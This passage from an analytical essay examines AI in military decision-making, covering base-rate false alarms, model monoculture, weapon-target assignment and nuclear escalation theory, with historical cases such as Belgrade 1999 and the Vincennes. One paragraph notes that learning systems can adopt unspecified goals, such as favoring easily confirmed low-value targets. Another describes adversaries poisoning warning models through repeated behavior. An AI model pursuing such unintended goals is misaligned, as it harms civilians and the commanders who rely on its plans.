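Although the AI is much better than the analysts, about 99% of its alarms are false. Only one of the 10,000 ships is guilty, and the AI wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,999, or about 100. An officer who knows that the system catches 99% of guilty ships may think a flagged ship is 99% likely to be guilty, when the real chance is about 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the AI could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent ship in 10,000.

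The bottom row shows what could happen once the navy has the system. Because the AI is quick and cheap to run, the navy screens 100,000 ships instead of the 10,000 its analysts screened. False alarms rise from about 500 to about 1,000, even though the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%. The navy also catches nearly all of the ten guilty ships, while its analysts could expect to catch one at most.

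Whether that is a good trade depends on what the navy does after an alarm. If an analyst rechecks a photograph, a thousand alarms are manageable. If the navy sends armed boarding parties, it will board a thousand innocent ships, some of them probably Chinese, and any boarding could turn into a fight. In 2026, AI-generated information about a Chinese ship nearly led to an American military operation, The Jerusalem Post reported.

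If the analysts recheck the AI's 1,000 or so alarms and make mistakes at their usual rate, they will clear 95% of the innocent ships. That leaves about 50 false alarms and nine real ones, so roughly one alarm in seven is now real. The analysts also examine only 1,000 ships, a tenth of their old workload. Having software search widely and people check what it finds is probably the best way to use such a system. But these figures assume that the analysts' mistakes are independent of the AI's. If an odd detour leads both the AI and the analysts to flag an innocent ship, the recheck will not clear it.

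### Many headquarters, one model

Independent mistakes tend to cancel out when judgments are combined. Suppose three of the analysts judge each ship separately and go by majority vote. Together they catch about 97% of the guilty ships and wrongly flag only 0.7% of the innocent ones, compared with 1% for the AI. Three headquarters that run the same AI on the same data gain nothing by voting, because they always agree. They still catch 99% of the guilty ships and wrongly flag 1% of the innocent ones, and an officer who asks another headquarters for a second opinion will get the same answer.

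Computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, which showed that institutions lose the benefit of having many decision-makers when they all use one model. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), the 2021 paper also showed that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each institution and still produce worse results overall than noisier, independent evaluators.

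*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the effect in language models that answered 50 forecasting questions. The errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. By a standard formula, 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), ten such agents are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten agents trading together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent working alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

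Forecasting questions are quite different from military decisions, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that such estimates can shrink almost to nothing when a researcher chooses a different baseline for how often independent models would agree. Two good models will both get the easy questions right, for example, without sharing any flaw. Human analysts are not fully independent either, since they attend the same schools and read the same reports. For a headquarters, the more practical question is whether its second opinion could have caught a particular mistake, and another copy of the same model working from the same data rarely could.

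Militaries could deliberately use a variety of models. For many tasks, several models are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases, and these disagreements could prompt a person to look more closely. The Department of War's January 2026 memo helps a little by requiring open designs that let programs swap components. But Hegseth's purpose was to upgrade quickly, and a military that moves everyone to the newest model at once will still lack variety.

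### Three missiles, two targets

Allocating forces is a different sort of problem, made difficult by the number of possible combinations. A specialist called a weaponeer matches munitions to targets, as Defense One describes, but the aircraft also depend on one another. If planners move an aircraft to a new target, it may need a tanker assigned to another mission, so one change can upset the whole schedule. One of the two CSET authors saw this happen in Iraq in 2003, when General Tommy Franks had to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had become urgent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that delivery companies reschedule their vehicles all day. They think similar software could draft an allocation in minutes, and that the step might take a few hours with human review, instead of 12 to 18. They would leave the weaponeering to experienced people.

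Mathematicians call the core of the task the weapon-target assignment problem. If each missile independently has a chance p of destroying a target of value V, the target's chance of surviving n missiles is (1 − p)ⁿ, and its expected surviving value is V × (1 − p)ⁿ. The best plan minimizes the sum of these expected values over all the targets. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026) gives the general version, in which each weapon can have a different chance against each target.

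In an invented example, planners face two targets, worth 10 and 6, and have three missiles, each with a 0.5 chance of destroying its target. They can divide the missiles in four ways. The right-hand column shows the results when they add a penalty to any plan that attacks the first target.

| Missiles at first target | Missiles at second target | Expected surviving value | With a penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
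| 3 | 0 | 1.25 + 6 = 7.25 | 15.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 + 3 = **5.5** | 13.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 | 14.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 0.75 = 10.75 | **10.75** |

Without the penalty, the best plan is to fire two missiles at the first target and one at the second. A commander who fired all three at the more valuable target would do noticeably worse.

The number of ways to assign 200 weapons to 200 targets has 461 digits, and an exact solution takes at least several tens of minutes. Commanders typically need an answer within seconds, according to *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025). Faster computers can only partly solve this. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) cites a 1986 proof that the problem is NP-complete, which means roughly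 that nobody knows a method that finds the best answer quickly in every large case. When time is short, software therefore often produces a good plan that may not be the best one. That plan may still be much better than one a tired staff could work out on a spreadsheet.

Now suppose the first target is a command post that also serves China's nuclear forces. To reflect the risk of escalation, the planners add a penalty of 8 to every plan that targets it. The best plan is now to fire all three missiles at the second target. In the first version, the software correctly found the best plan, but only for a goal that did not account for the nuclear forces.

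The penalty also has to be about the right size. At any figure above 5.25, the software spares the command post. If the staff had set the penalty at 5, the software would have recommended hitting it with two missiles, and a commander who saw only the recommended plan would not know that a slightly larger penalty would have changed it. The staff cannot calculate the right figure, because it depends on how China's leaders would react.

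The basic formula also gives no reason to hold fire. Every launcher has to take a target, and even if some could wait, each extra missile would lower the total a little more. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) addresses this by also minimizing the cost of the weapons. In the example, if the planner aims each missile where it does the most damage, the first removes 5 points of enemy value, the second 3 and the third 2.5. With two goals, there is no single best plan. The software can list the most damage that one, two or three missiles would do, but a person has to decide how much a missile saved for next week is worth.

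Systems that learn from feedback can adopt a wrong goal that no one specified. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a model might learn to favor low-value targets because they are easier to confirm, and they warn of tactically efficient plans that neglect political consequences. Lacey expects machines to pursue a commander's intent "ruthlessly". He writes that past war plans could leave many moral questions to the officers who carried them out, but a plan for machines will have to spell out, before the fighting starts, what they must not do. Planners would therefore have to consider the command post in advance.

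## The argument that AI speeds escalation

An AI system that finds targets quickly and rarely errs gives the opposing military more to fear and less time to think. Most of the case for AI in command leaves out this effect because it covers only one military at a time.

The argument that AI in military command makes war more likely is mostly theory, because no two nuclear powers have gone through a crisis in which both had mature versions of the software. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) finds it hard to make even a weak empirical claim about the effect, and thinks people can build a logical case either way. He is a political scientist who held a senior Pentagon post on emerging technology until 2024. The useful test is whether each step in a proposed series of events would lead to the next.

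### Less time to decide

Suppose Chinese ships and aircraft start a large exercise around Taiwan. Software at the American headquarters flags the activity within seconds and offers options within minutes. Chinese officers know that the Americans can now act within an hour instead of a day, so they speed up their own decisions and put missile units on alert. The American software detects the alert, and the American staff moves faster too.

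RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, discusses Joint Sword-2024A, an exercise China held around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te took office. Foreign governments could plausibly read the exercise as a political message, as coercion or as preparation for war. AI can flag such activity in seconds, but leaders still have to consult allies and weigh the explanations. Because they need less confidence to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion, they send surveillance aircraft or raise readiness while they are still unsure. The rival may mistake the surveillance for targeting, so even a prudent step can make the crisis worse.

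Horowitz expects leaders under time pressure to rely more on intuition and less on deliberation. He adds that a government afraid of losing a conventional war quickly might adopt riskier nuclear plans, such as launching on warning of an attack or letting local commanders decide when to launch.

Software only partly determines how quickly decisions must be made, though. Unlike a ship's crew under missile attack, a president deciding whether to enter a war over Taiwan can usually take another day, unless waiting would cause the country an irreversible loss. The time pressure on leaders therefore comes largely from the fear of a first strike.

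### Flash war

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems start or widen before people can step in. He takes the idea from flash crashes in the stock market.

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes. At the bottom, the Dow Jones index was down more than 9%, and about $1 trillion in market value had disappeared. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, the fall began with a large sale of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500. High-frequency trading programs then traded rapidly back and forth and drove prices down further. Human investors worsened the fall by selling too, although each sale could make sense for the seller.

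Automated escalation might start with American drones near Taiwan that are programmed to move closer to any radar tracking them. Chinese air-defense software turns on more radars as the drones approach. The drones' software classifies the extra radars as preparation to fire and starts jamming them. The Chinese software classifies the jamming as an attack and launches missiles. Engineers on each side could test their own rules but not how the two systems interact, because neither side has the other's software.

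Stock exchanges now have "circuit breakers" that halt trading in a single stock when its price moves too fast. They can do this because they control the market, but no one has similar control over a battlefield. The Center's article suggests a treaty under which military AI on all sides would pause offensive action if some measure of escalation, such as the number of troops, fronts and types of weapon, rose too quickly. It concedes that an aggressor might escalate slowly enough to avoid triggering the pause. A bigger obstacle is probably that no military wants weapons that an enemy can pause by escalating.

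The analogy with the flash crash is weaker for decision support. Trading programs had permission to trade, whereas Maven's users still have to approve a strike, which slows the process. The analogy fits automated air defenses, drone swarms and cyber operations much better. Even there, the likely result is a rapid skirmish that destroys some drones and perhaps a ship. Leaders would then have to decide what to do while angry and badly informed, and they could not undo the damage, whereas share prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon.

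### Fear of a disarming or blinding strike

China keeps many of its nuclear missiles on trucks so that they can survive an attack. If Beijing believed that American software could track those trucks, in a crisis it might disperse the missiles, put them on high alert or, in the worst case, launch them before it lost them.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) draws on three workshops that the RAND Corporation held with AI and nuclear experts in 2017. It concludes that a tracking system can be destabilizing even if it does not work, as long as the other side believes it might. It also suggests that a nearly effective system could be more dangerous than a working one, and that both Russia and China seemed to believe the United States was pursuing this tracking ability.

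RAND's modeling shows that destroying one of China's missile trucks is hard because the truck can drive away while the warhead is in flight. If the flight takes ten minutes, covering the area the truck could reach requires three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones, even though each destroys everything for kilometers around. Nuclear cruise missiles launched from nearby could destroy the truck with one or two warheads, and conventional weapons might be enough from very close range. An attacker would therefore have to bring forces close to the trucks, and would then have only minutes to strike. In a Taiwan war, American forces would gather near China anyway, and Beijing could not be sure that they had come only for Taiwan.

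Horowitz doubts that AI will make a disarming strike practical. The attacker would have to track all of China's missile trucks at once across a very large country and hit them before they moved, while China tried to hide them. Submarines are also hard to track, because small underwater drones have little power and radio works poorly underwater. He is probably right that a disarming strike will remain very risky, since one surviving missile could destroy a city. But Beijing's fear depends on what its generals think the technology can do, even if they are wrong.

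A blinding strike would hit satellites, data links and command centers instead of weapons. The more a military relies on a shared, AI-processed picture of the battlefield, the more such a strike would hurt it. If both sides depend on these networks, each has a reason to attack the other's early.

### A threshold for striking first

A simple model shows how these fears affect a decision. A side loses *a* if it strikes first, *b* if it is struck first, and nothing if there is peace. If it believes the enemy will attack with probability *p*, waiting has an expected loss of *p* × *b*, while striking has a certain loss of *a*. Striking looks better once *p* is greater than *a*/*b*.

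In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) derived essentially this threshold for the United States and the Soviet Union and called it the "critical risk". The costs below are invented.

| Situation | Cost of striking first (*a*) | Cost of being struck first (*b*) | Threshold (*a*/*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI targeting | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| The enemy's AI makes its first strike more destructive | 60 | 150 | 0.40 |
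| Both sides have such AI | 45 | 150 | 0.30 |
| Most forces would survive a first strike | 60 | 65 | 0.92 |

When the enemy's faster targeting raises *b* from 100 to 150, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The side now needs less evidence before a first strike looks sensible, even though it has become no more aggressive. If its own AI also makes its first strike more effective, *a* falls and the threshold drops further, to 0.3.

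Ellsberg used this reasoning against a plan to station unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. The missiles would strengthen a surprise American attack on the Soviet Union, but the Soviets could easily destroy them by firing first. He estimated that they would therefore lower the threshold for striking first on both sides. An AI targeting network that relies on a few exposed satellites and data centers could have the same fault.

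False alarms matter because they raise *p*. Suppose Chinese leaders in a crisis put the chance of an American attack at 10%, and their warning software catches 90% of real attacks but also raises an alarm in 10% of cases without one. In 100 such crises, ten would involve real attacks, nine of which would set off the alarm. The 90 crises without an attack would also produce nine alarms. Half of all alarms would be real, so an alarm should raise *p* from 0.1 to 0.5. In the model, the leaders would still wait if their threshold were 0.6 but would strike if it were 0.4.

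The same alarm on a quiet day, when the chance of attack is perhaps 0.1%, would raise the estimate only to about 0.9%. During the crisis, a second alarm from an independent system would raise the estimate from 50% to 90%. A second alarm from another copy of the same software should not change the estimate, but leaders might still take it as confirmation.

### When one side's fear feeds the other's

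One side's estimate of the danger depends partly on how frightened the other side is, though Ellsberg's formula treats it simply as a number. The economist Schelling (1980), who first published this analysis in the late 1950s, imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

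Schelling asked whether two calm, calculating players would talk themselves into a war this way, and found that in the simplest case they would not. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He gave each side some chance of attacking through madness or by mistake, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. If both chances are below 50%, such as 20% each, both sides still hold back, and worrying about the other side's worries adds nothing to the danger. If either chance is above 50%, both attack.

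Each side's fear of attack increases the other's if they are nervous or rely on imperfect warning systems. When danger rises, a sensible government makes its alarm more sensitive and accepts more false alarms. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival makes its own alarm more sensitive too. Schelling noted that an agreement to stop this would be hard to enforce, because neither side can see how much evidence the other will require before attacking. A foreign government cannot see the alarm setting inside an AI model either.

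The model leaves out a great deal. Besides striking or doing nothing, leaders can disperse forces, call the other government or wait an hour for better information, and waiting usually lets them strike later if they have to. Real leaders do not know *a* or *b*, they disagree with one another, and many would recoil from starting a nuclear war whatever the result of the calculation.

Keeping the peace may also involve losses. If Beijing expects holding back to mean the permanent loss of Taiwan, and values that loss at 30, the original threshold falls from 0.6 to (60 − 30)/(100 − 30), or about 0.43. A political setback can therefore reduce stability nearly as much as a new targeting system. Ellsberg called his framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions", and that description also fits this one.

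### Attacks on entangled forces

An American military staff wants to stop Chinese conventional missiles from hitting its ships. Software traces the launchers' communications to a command post and ranks the post as the best target because many units depend on it. American aircraft destroy the post. It also passed orders to nuclear units, so officers in Beijing have lost contact with part of their deterrent and have to consider whether a nuclear attack is next.

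The worry about unintended escalation predates AI. Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), which the Atlantic Council (2021) lists among the most important works on the subject, argued that a conventional war could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces even if nobody intended it to. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, revisited such Cold War thinking to ask what AI would add. The article draws on scholars who hold that technology helps cause wars more through its political effects than through changes on the battlefield. In the example, the strike would matter less than what Beijing concluded from it.

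In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, the physicist James Acton (2018) examined how this could happen through satellites and communications systems that serve both nuclear and conventional missions. He warned that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten these systems, including ones in space or far from the fighting. Both countries face this danger. For example, American early-warning satellites can detect a nuclear attack and also help defend against conventional missiles. If China attacked them to help its conventional missiles get through, Washington might think China was preparing to use nuclear weapons, an error Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". He also describes a "damage-limitation window", a period in which a government fears that it will soon lose the ability to limit the harm from a nuclear war and feels pressure to act first.

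Dual-use missiles such as the DF-26, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, pose a similar risk. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton says China would see it as "extremely escalatory" if American forces destroyed nuclear-armed ones by mistake.

AI probably makes the problem worse mainly by finding more targets. A tool that ranks command posts by how many units depend on them will tend to put the posts that conventional and nuclear forces share near the top. But software can also keep a list of shared sites and warn planners away from them more reliably than a tired officer could, though only for sites that American intelligence has correctly identified. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar responding to Sisson, thinks that telling conventional from nuclear delivery systems is often technically impossible.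 He would put more effort into helping leaders judge in real time what a strike or a malfunction means.

### Signals that nobody can read

Governments use military moves to communicate. They may turn a ship toward an opponent as a threat, or away as an offer to reduce tensions. If an uncrewed American ship turns toward a Chinese task force off Taiwan, Beijing may not know whether the president ordered the turn, a local commander approved it, or the navigation software was avoiding a fishing boat. It may then mistake an accident for a threat and escalate, or dismiss a serious warning from Washington as an accident.

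Sisson describes an AI-related crisis as starting with either a technical failure or a government's decision, but the other side sees only what the machine does. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who also responded to Sisson, notes that an observer can rarely tell whether a drone or satellite uses AI at all. An American assurance that a human approved the move might not show that a person really decided on it, because, as Sun points out, the human nominally in control of many systems gives little more than formal approval.

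A government could send barely supervised machines into a crisis to worry its rival. Thomas Schelling compared threats of this kind to rocking a boat. Nobody believes a passenger who threatens to drown everyone on purpose, but people take notice if the passenger rocks the boat so that it might tip over. The tactic works only if the danger is real, so some governments that try it will eventually have an accident.

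Governments misread each other long before AI, as Washington and Beijing did in 1950, and they can explain themselves over a hotline if the other side answers. Leaders can also blame an incident on a software malfunction. If both governments want to avoid a fight, that explanation may be easier to accept than an admiral's apology. It helps only if it is believable, which is less likely if governments have already used it to cover deliberate provocations.

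### Corrupted and deceived sensors

Geist and Lohn point out that a state could fool an enemy's warning system without breaking into it, by behaving in a misleading way over a long period and letting the software learn from that behavior. For example, China might hold the same exercise near Taiwan every summer, with the same ships loading at the same ports, until an American model learned to classify the pattern as harmless. One year the ships could continue to Taiwan, and the model might not raise a warning. A leader who believed the deception would work might take a risk that uncertainty would otherwise have prevented.

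Deception can also make a threat appear where none exists. Shanahan warns that an adversary could fake a recording of a political or military leader, or use language models to produce tailored disinformation that distorts warning indicators. A third party that wanted a war between Washington and Beijing could do the same. A language model may also invent a threatening report without any adversary's involvement.

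A false report has to get past several checks before it can do much harm. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose borrowing a method from nuclear power plants, in which engineers draw a tree of everything that could go wrong and estimate a probability for each branch. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten false threats enter an American system each year, other sensors fail to correct one in 20, and human analysts miss one in 50 of those that remain. Then 10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.01 false threats reach senior leaders each year, or about one a century. If the analysts come to trust the software and miss half, the figure rises to 0.25, or one every four years.

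In that example, people have stopped checking as carefully, though the sensors and software have not changed. The multiplication also assumes that the checks fail independently, but a good deception might defeat several at once.

Deception can also make a crisis safer. If Beijing is confident that decoys and doctored images will keep American software from finding its mobile missiles, it has less reason to use them early. Experts at RAND's second workshop disagreed about whether such deception would work. A group of mostly nuclear specialists thought AI could learn to track the launchers, while a group that included a leading expert on AI-generated fakes thought states could fool the AI.

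### The argument that AI buys time

The opposing argument is that the same speed can give leaders more time. If software detects a missile launch sooner, they have longer to consider it before anything lands. Horowitz thinks this could allow more careful thought in a crisis and reduce the pressure to act on a false warning. The gain could be larger in a slower crisis. If a rumor spread that China had begun loading an invasion fleet, analysts might need a day to go through images of every port. Software could do it in ten minutes, leaving officials the rest of the day to check the result and call Beijing.

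Better surveillance can also show that a fear is unfounded. In the threshold example, a false alarm raised the leaders' estimate of the probability of an attack from 0.1 to 0.5. If an independent system of the same quality then detects nothing, the estimate falls back to 0.1. A side with a threshold of 0.4 would strike after the alarm alone but wait after the second result.

Geist and Lohn describe a longer-term benefit. If armies cannot prepare an attack in secret, their neighbors have less reason to fear one. Allies need less reassurance, a country such as the United States could keep fewer nuclear weapons, and its rivals might then relax as well. In the most optimistic version, a government would share its AI adviser on escalation with its opponent, so that neither side had to guess how the other would react. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the opponent could then act just short of what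 would trigger escalation, or look for ways to fool the adviser.

Leaders also have strong reasons not to act hastily, even when AI recommends action quickly. They want to control how a conflict escalates, and Horowitz argues that many warnings about AI assume governments will ignore that interest. Militaries want systems that work, and they are especially cautious with nuclear weapons. An American president who started a war over Taiwan could lose the next election, and Chinese leaders who started one might lose power. CNAS found that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorization, which supports this argument.

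Too little trust in AI can also be dangerous. Horowitz describes a "trust gap" in which a technology works better than its users believe. If officers disregard a good system that identifies an alarm as false, their caution about AI makes an accident more likely.

Hegseth wrote in a memo to the Pentagon that "speed wins", which suggests that the military will use some of the time AI saves to strike sooner. Better surveillance also reassures only the side that has it. Washington may see clearly that no invasion is coming while Beijing sees only more American drones. Geist and Lohn think surveillance could calm both sides only if they had equivalent abilities, peaceful intentions and justified confidence in their systems. The United States and China do not clearly meet any of those conditions. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, but he thinks the harm from much faster nuclear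 decisions or less human involvement would probably outweigh the benefits.

### What decides between the two

The most important condition is whether each country believes its nuclear forces would survive an attack. In the bottom row of the threshold table, a side whose forces would mostly survive holds back until it is 92% sure of being attacked, so a single false alarm in a crisis would not be enough to make it strike. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" whenever warning lights flashed. Horowitz similarly concludes that countries confident they could retaliate have little reason to take dangerous risks with automation, while those that fear a disarming strike may be tempted to. He expects autocrats who distrust their own soldiers to be more tempted as well, which is a concern because Xi Jinping has removed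 much of China's top command.

Faster warning can give leaders more time to decide or just lead them to overreact sooner, depending on the procedures they follow. RSIS suggests that before acting on an AI-enabled warning, leaders ask whether they could reverse the response, whether others would see it, and whether it would create commitments or close off other options. By that test, calling in more analysts is much safer than moving an aircraft carrier.

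Trust also has to match how well a system works. Horowitz expects the greatest danger early in a technology's life, when users tend to trust it too much. The experts at RAND's workshops thought the riskiest period would come just after AI made something new possible. Both expect the danger to fall as people learn a system's limits, but the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models could keep its officers in that early stage indefinitely.

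## Errors before AI: US-China crises and automated air defences

People and older machines have already made many of the errors described in the escalation argument. The reports on those errors are detailed because investigators had recordings, maps and witnesses. They show how a failure happened but can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because militaries rarely investigate cases in which an air-defense crew correctly held its fire.

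### Belgrade, 1999

On the night of May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, the US Air Force dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 other people. The bombs landed where the planners had aimed them, but the planners had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency some 300 meters away.

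The CIA had the agency's street address but not the coordinates needed to bomb it. None of the three maps the CIA used showed the agency, so an intelligence officer estimated its position. According to the *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, the officer took numbered buildings about a mile away, drew parallel lines from them to the agency's street, and wrongly assumed that the house numbers ran the same way on both. The Army uses this method to find rough locations in the field. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) acknowledges that nobody asked how the officer had located the target at any of the three meetings that reviewed it. The file carried no warning that the location was an estimate, so reviewers in Europe and at the Pentagon treated it as a fact.

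The databases should have caught the mistake, but every military and intelligence database that listed the embassy still had it at its old site, about four miles away. The embassy had moved in 1996, American officials had visited the new building, and its address was in the phone book. The list of places not to bomb shared its information with the target list, so it contained the same error. European Command's check only compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those a mapping analyst had put into the database. The single shared record that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend would not have helped, because nobody had entered the move. Outdated data also reportedly contributed to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

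One intelligence officer did suspect a mistake. He had come across the target by chance and remembered that the arms agency was a block away. On May 4 he telephoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his suspicion, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he returned on the afternoon of May 7, the building was on that night's target list. By the time he got through to Naples again, the aircraft was already on its way, and the officers there thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target. No senior manager heard his doubts in time. The CIA had been considering the target since March, and a faster process would only have given him less time.

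Chinese leaders assumed the attack was deliberate. The Chinese scholar Wu (2008) writes in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* that Washington's slow response then made things worse. President Clinton first expressed regret informally, to reporters, while defending the air war. Crowds damaged the US embassy in Beijing and burned the consul general's residence in Chengdu. Beijing suspended high-level military exchanges and at first declined to arrange a call over the presidential hotline.

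The crisis began to ease on May 10, when Clinton apologized publicly and Chinese police started to restrict the demonstrations. The two presidents spoke on May 14, and Washington later agreed to pay $4.5 million for the casualties and $28 million for the building. It probably also helped that no Chinese and American forces were facing each other. But Beijing did not accept the explanation. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* calls it "anything but convincing", and CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing* reported China's view that the United States must have known where the embassy was.

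China rejected the American explanation even though it was detailed, came with an apology and was apparently true. This weakens the hope that governments could defuse an incident by blaming a software malfunction. The case also supports more human checking, but another reviewer looking at the same databases would not have helped, because the review needed someone who knew Belgrade.

### Hainan, 2001

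On April 1, 2001, a Chinese F-8 fighter and a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed, and its pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The EP-3 fell at least 5,000 feet before its crew regained control and made an emergency landing at a Chinese base on Hainan. China held the 24 Americans for 11 days.

The second Chinese pilot said the EP-3 had veered into Wang's jet from 400 meters away. The Americans said their plane was flying straight on autopilot when Wang hit it on his third close pass. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) finds the Chinese version implausible, since a fighter at that distance could easily have avoided such a slow aircraft. It concludes that Wang probably misjudged a pass meant to impress or intimidate the crew. The Service works for the US Congress,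 so it is not neutral, but American crews had photographed Wang within 10 feet of their planes on earlier flights.

Each government had warned the other. PLA officers complained in May 2000 that American flights were coming too close to the coast, and the United States then increased the flights. Washington protested in December about dangerous interceptions, but the interceptions continued.

Wu argues that the collision became a crisis only because of how the two governments handled it. No Chinese official met the US ambassador for the first 12 hours. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage complained that it was "sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone", a problem that returned during the balloon crisis of 2023. The Pentagon moved three destroyers closer to Hainan, and President Bush publicly demanded the crew's return. President Jiang Zemin responded by demanding an apology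 and an end to the surveillance flights.

Both governments then put diplomats in charge. On April 3 the White House withdrew the destroyers, refused to send an aircraft carrier group and gave the State Department the lead. Beijing forbade the kind of student protests it had allowed in 1999 and gradually reduced its demands. On April 11 the US ambassador delivered a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the loss of the pilot and for the landing without clearance, and the crew left the next morning. Wu notes that Beijing stopped arguing about the cause once negotiations started, which raises the question of whether the PLA's reports to its own leaders had been accurate.

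A collision warning in the fighter might have saved Wang, although he had chosen to fly that close. The diplomacy gives little reason to automate more, because the solution depended on finding words that both governments could accept. Slow human advice had also helped in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when China was firing missiles into the sea near Taiwanese ports. Defense Secretary William Perry first proposed sending aircraft carriers through the strait. Two senior officers objected that this would be "unnecessarily provocative", and the carriers stayed out. A planning tool designed to find the strongest signal of support for Taiwan might well have ranked Perry's option first.

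### The Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after detecting it, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

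The mistake began with a transponder code, a radio signal that helps identify an aircraft. An operator briefly saw a code that Iranian F-14s used and announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator's equipment may still have been set to the area around the airfield and could have picked up a military plane there. The F-14 label spread through the control room. One officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show he had heard, but the contact remained labelled an F-14.

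A sailor then began to report that the plane was descending toward the ship. It was actually climbing through about 12,000 feet, and the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded this accurately. The screens of both the sailor and the officer advising Rogers would have shown the climb, but the officer passed on the report without checking it. Rogers had less than a minute to make his final decision. The investigation's medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of a story misperceives whatever does not fit it.

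The senior officers who reviewed the investigation defended that decision but disagreed about how much the false report of a descent had influenced it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report had been decisive, while General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal.

*The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania, 2018) blames the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 on a crew that trusted Aegis too much after the system misidentified the plane. The investigation suggests nearly the opposite, since Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and the crew overlooked correct data on its screens. The case therefore supports some more automation, such as Crowe's suggestion that the large displays show whether a contact is ascending or descending. It also supports getting a second human opinion.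 The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same plane and judged it no threat, partly because of its course and the absence of military radar signals.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews trusted their Patriot air-defense systems. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one American and one British, and killed three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

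The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Accepting a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias, and researchers have since measured it in experiments. The training encouraged it with good reason, since people would be too slow to counter a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days Patriot crews faced only nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

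Unusually, Patriot's successes are on record alongside its failures. The batteries engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged eight engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Patriot also mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But those two aircraft made up 18% of the 11 missiles and aircraft that Patriot engaged in these figures. This is the same base-rate problem that the navy faced when searching for one guilty ship in 10,000.

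The board recommended more operator control. That would help only if operators had good information, but the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Batteries also had weak links to other units, so an operator with doubts might have been unable to check with anyone else.

### The Gettysburg, 2024

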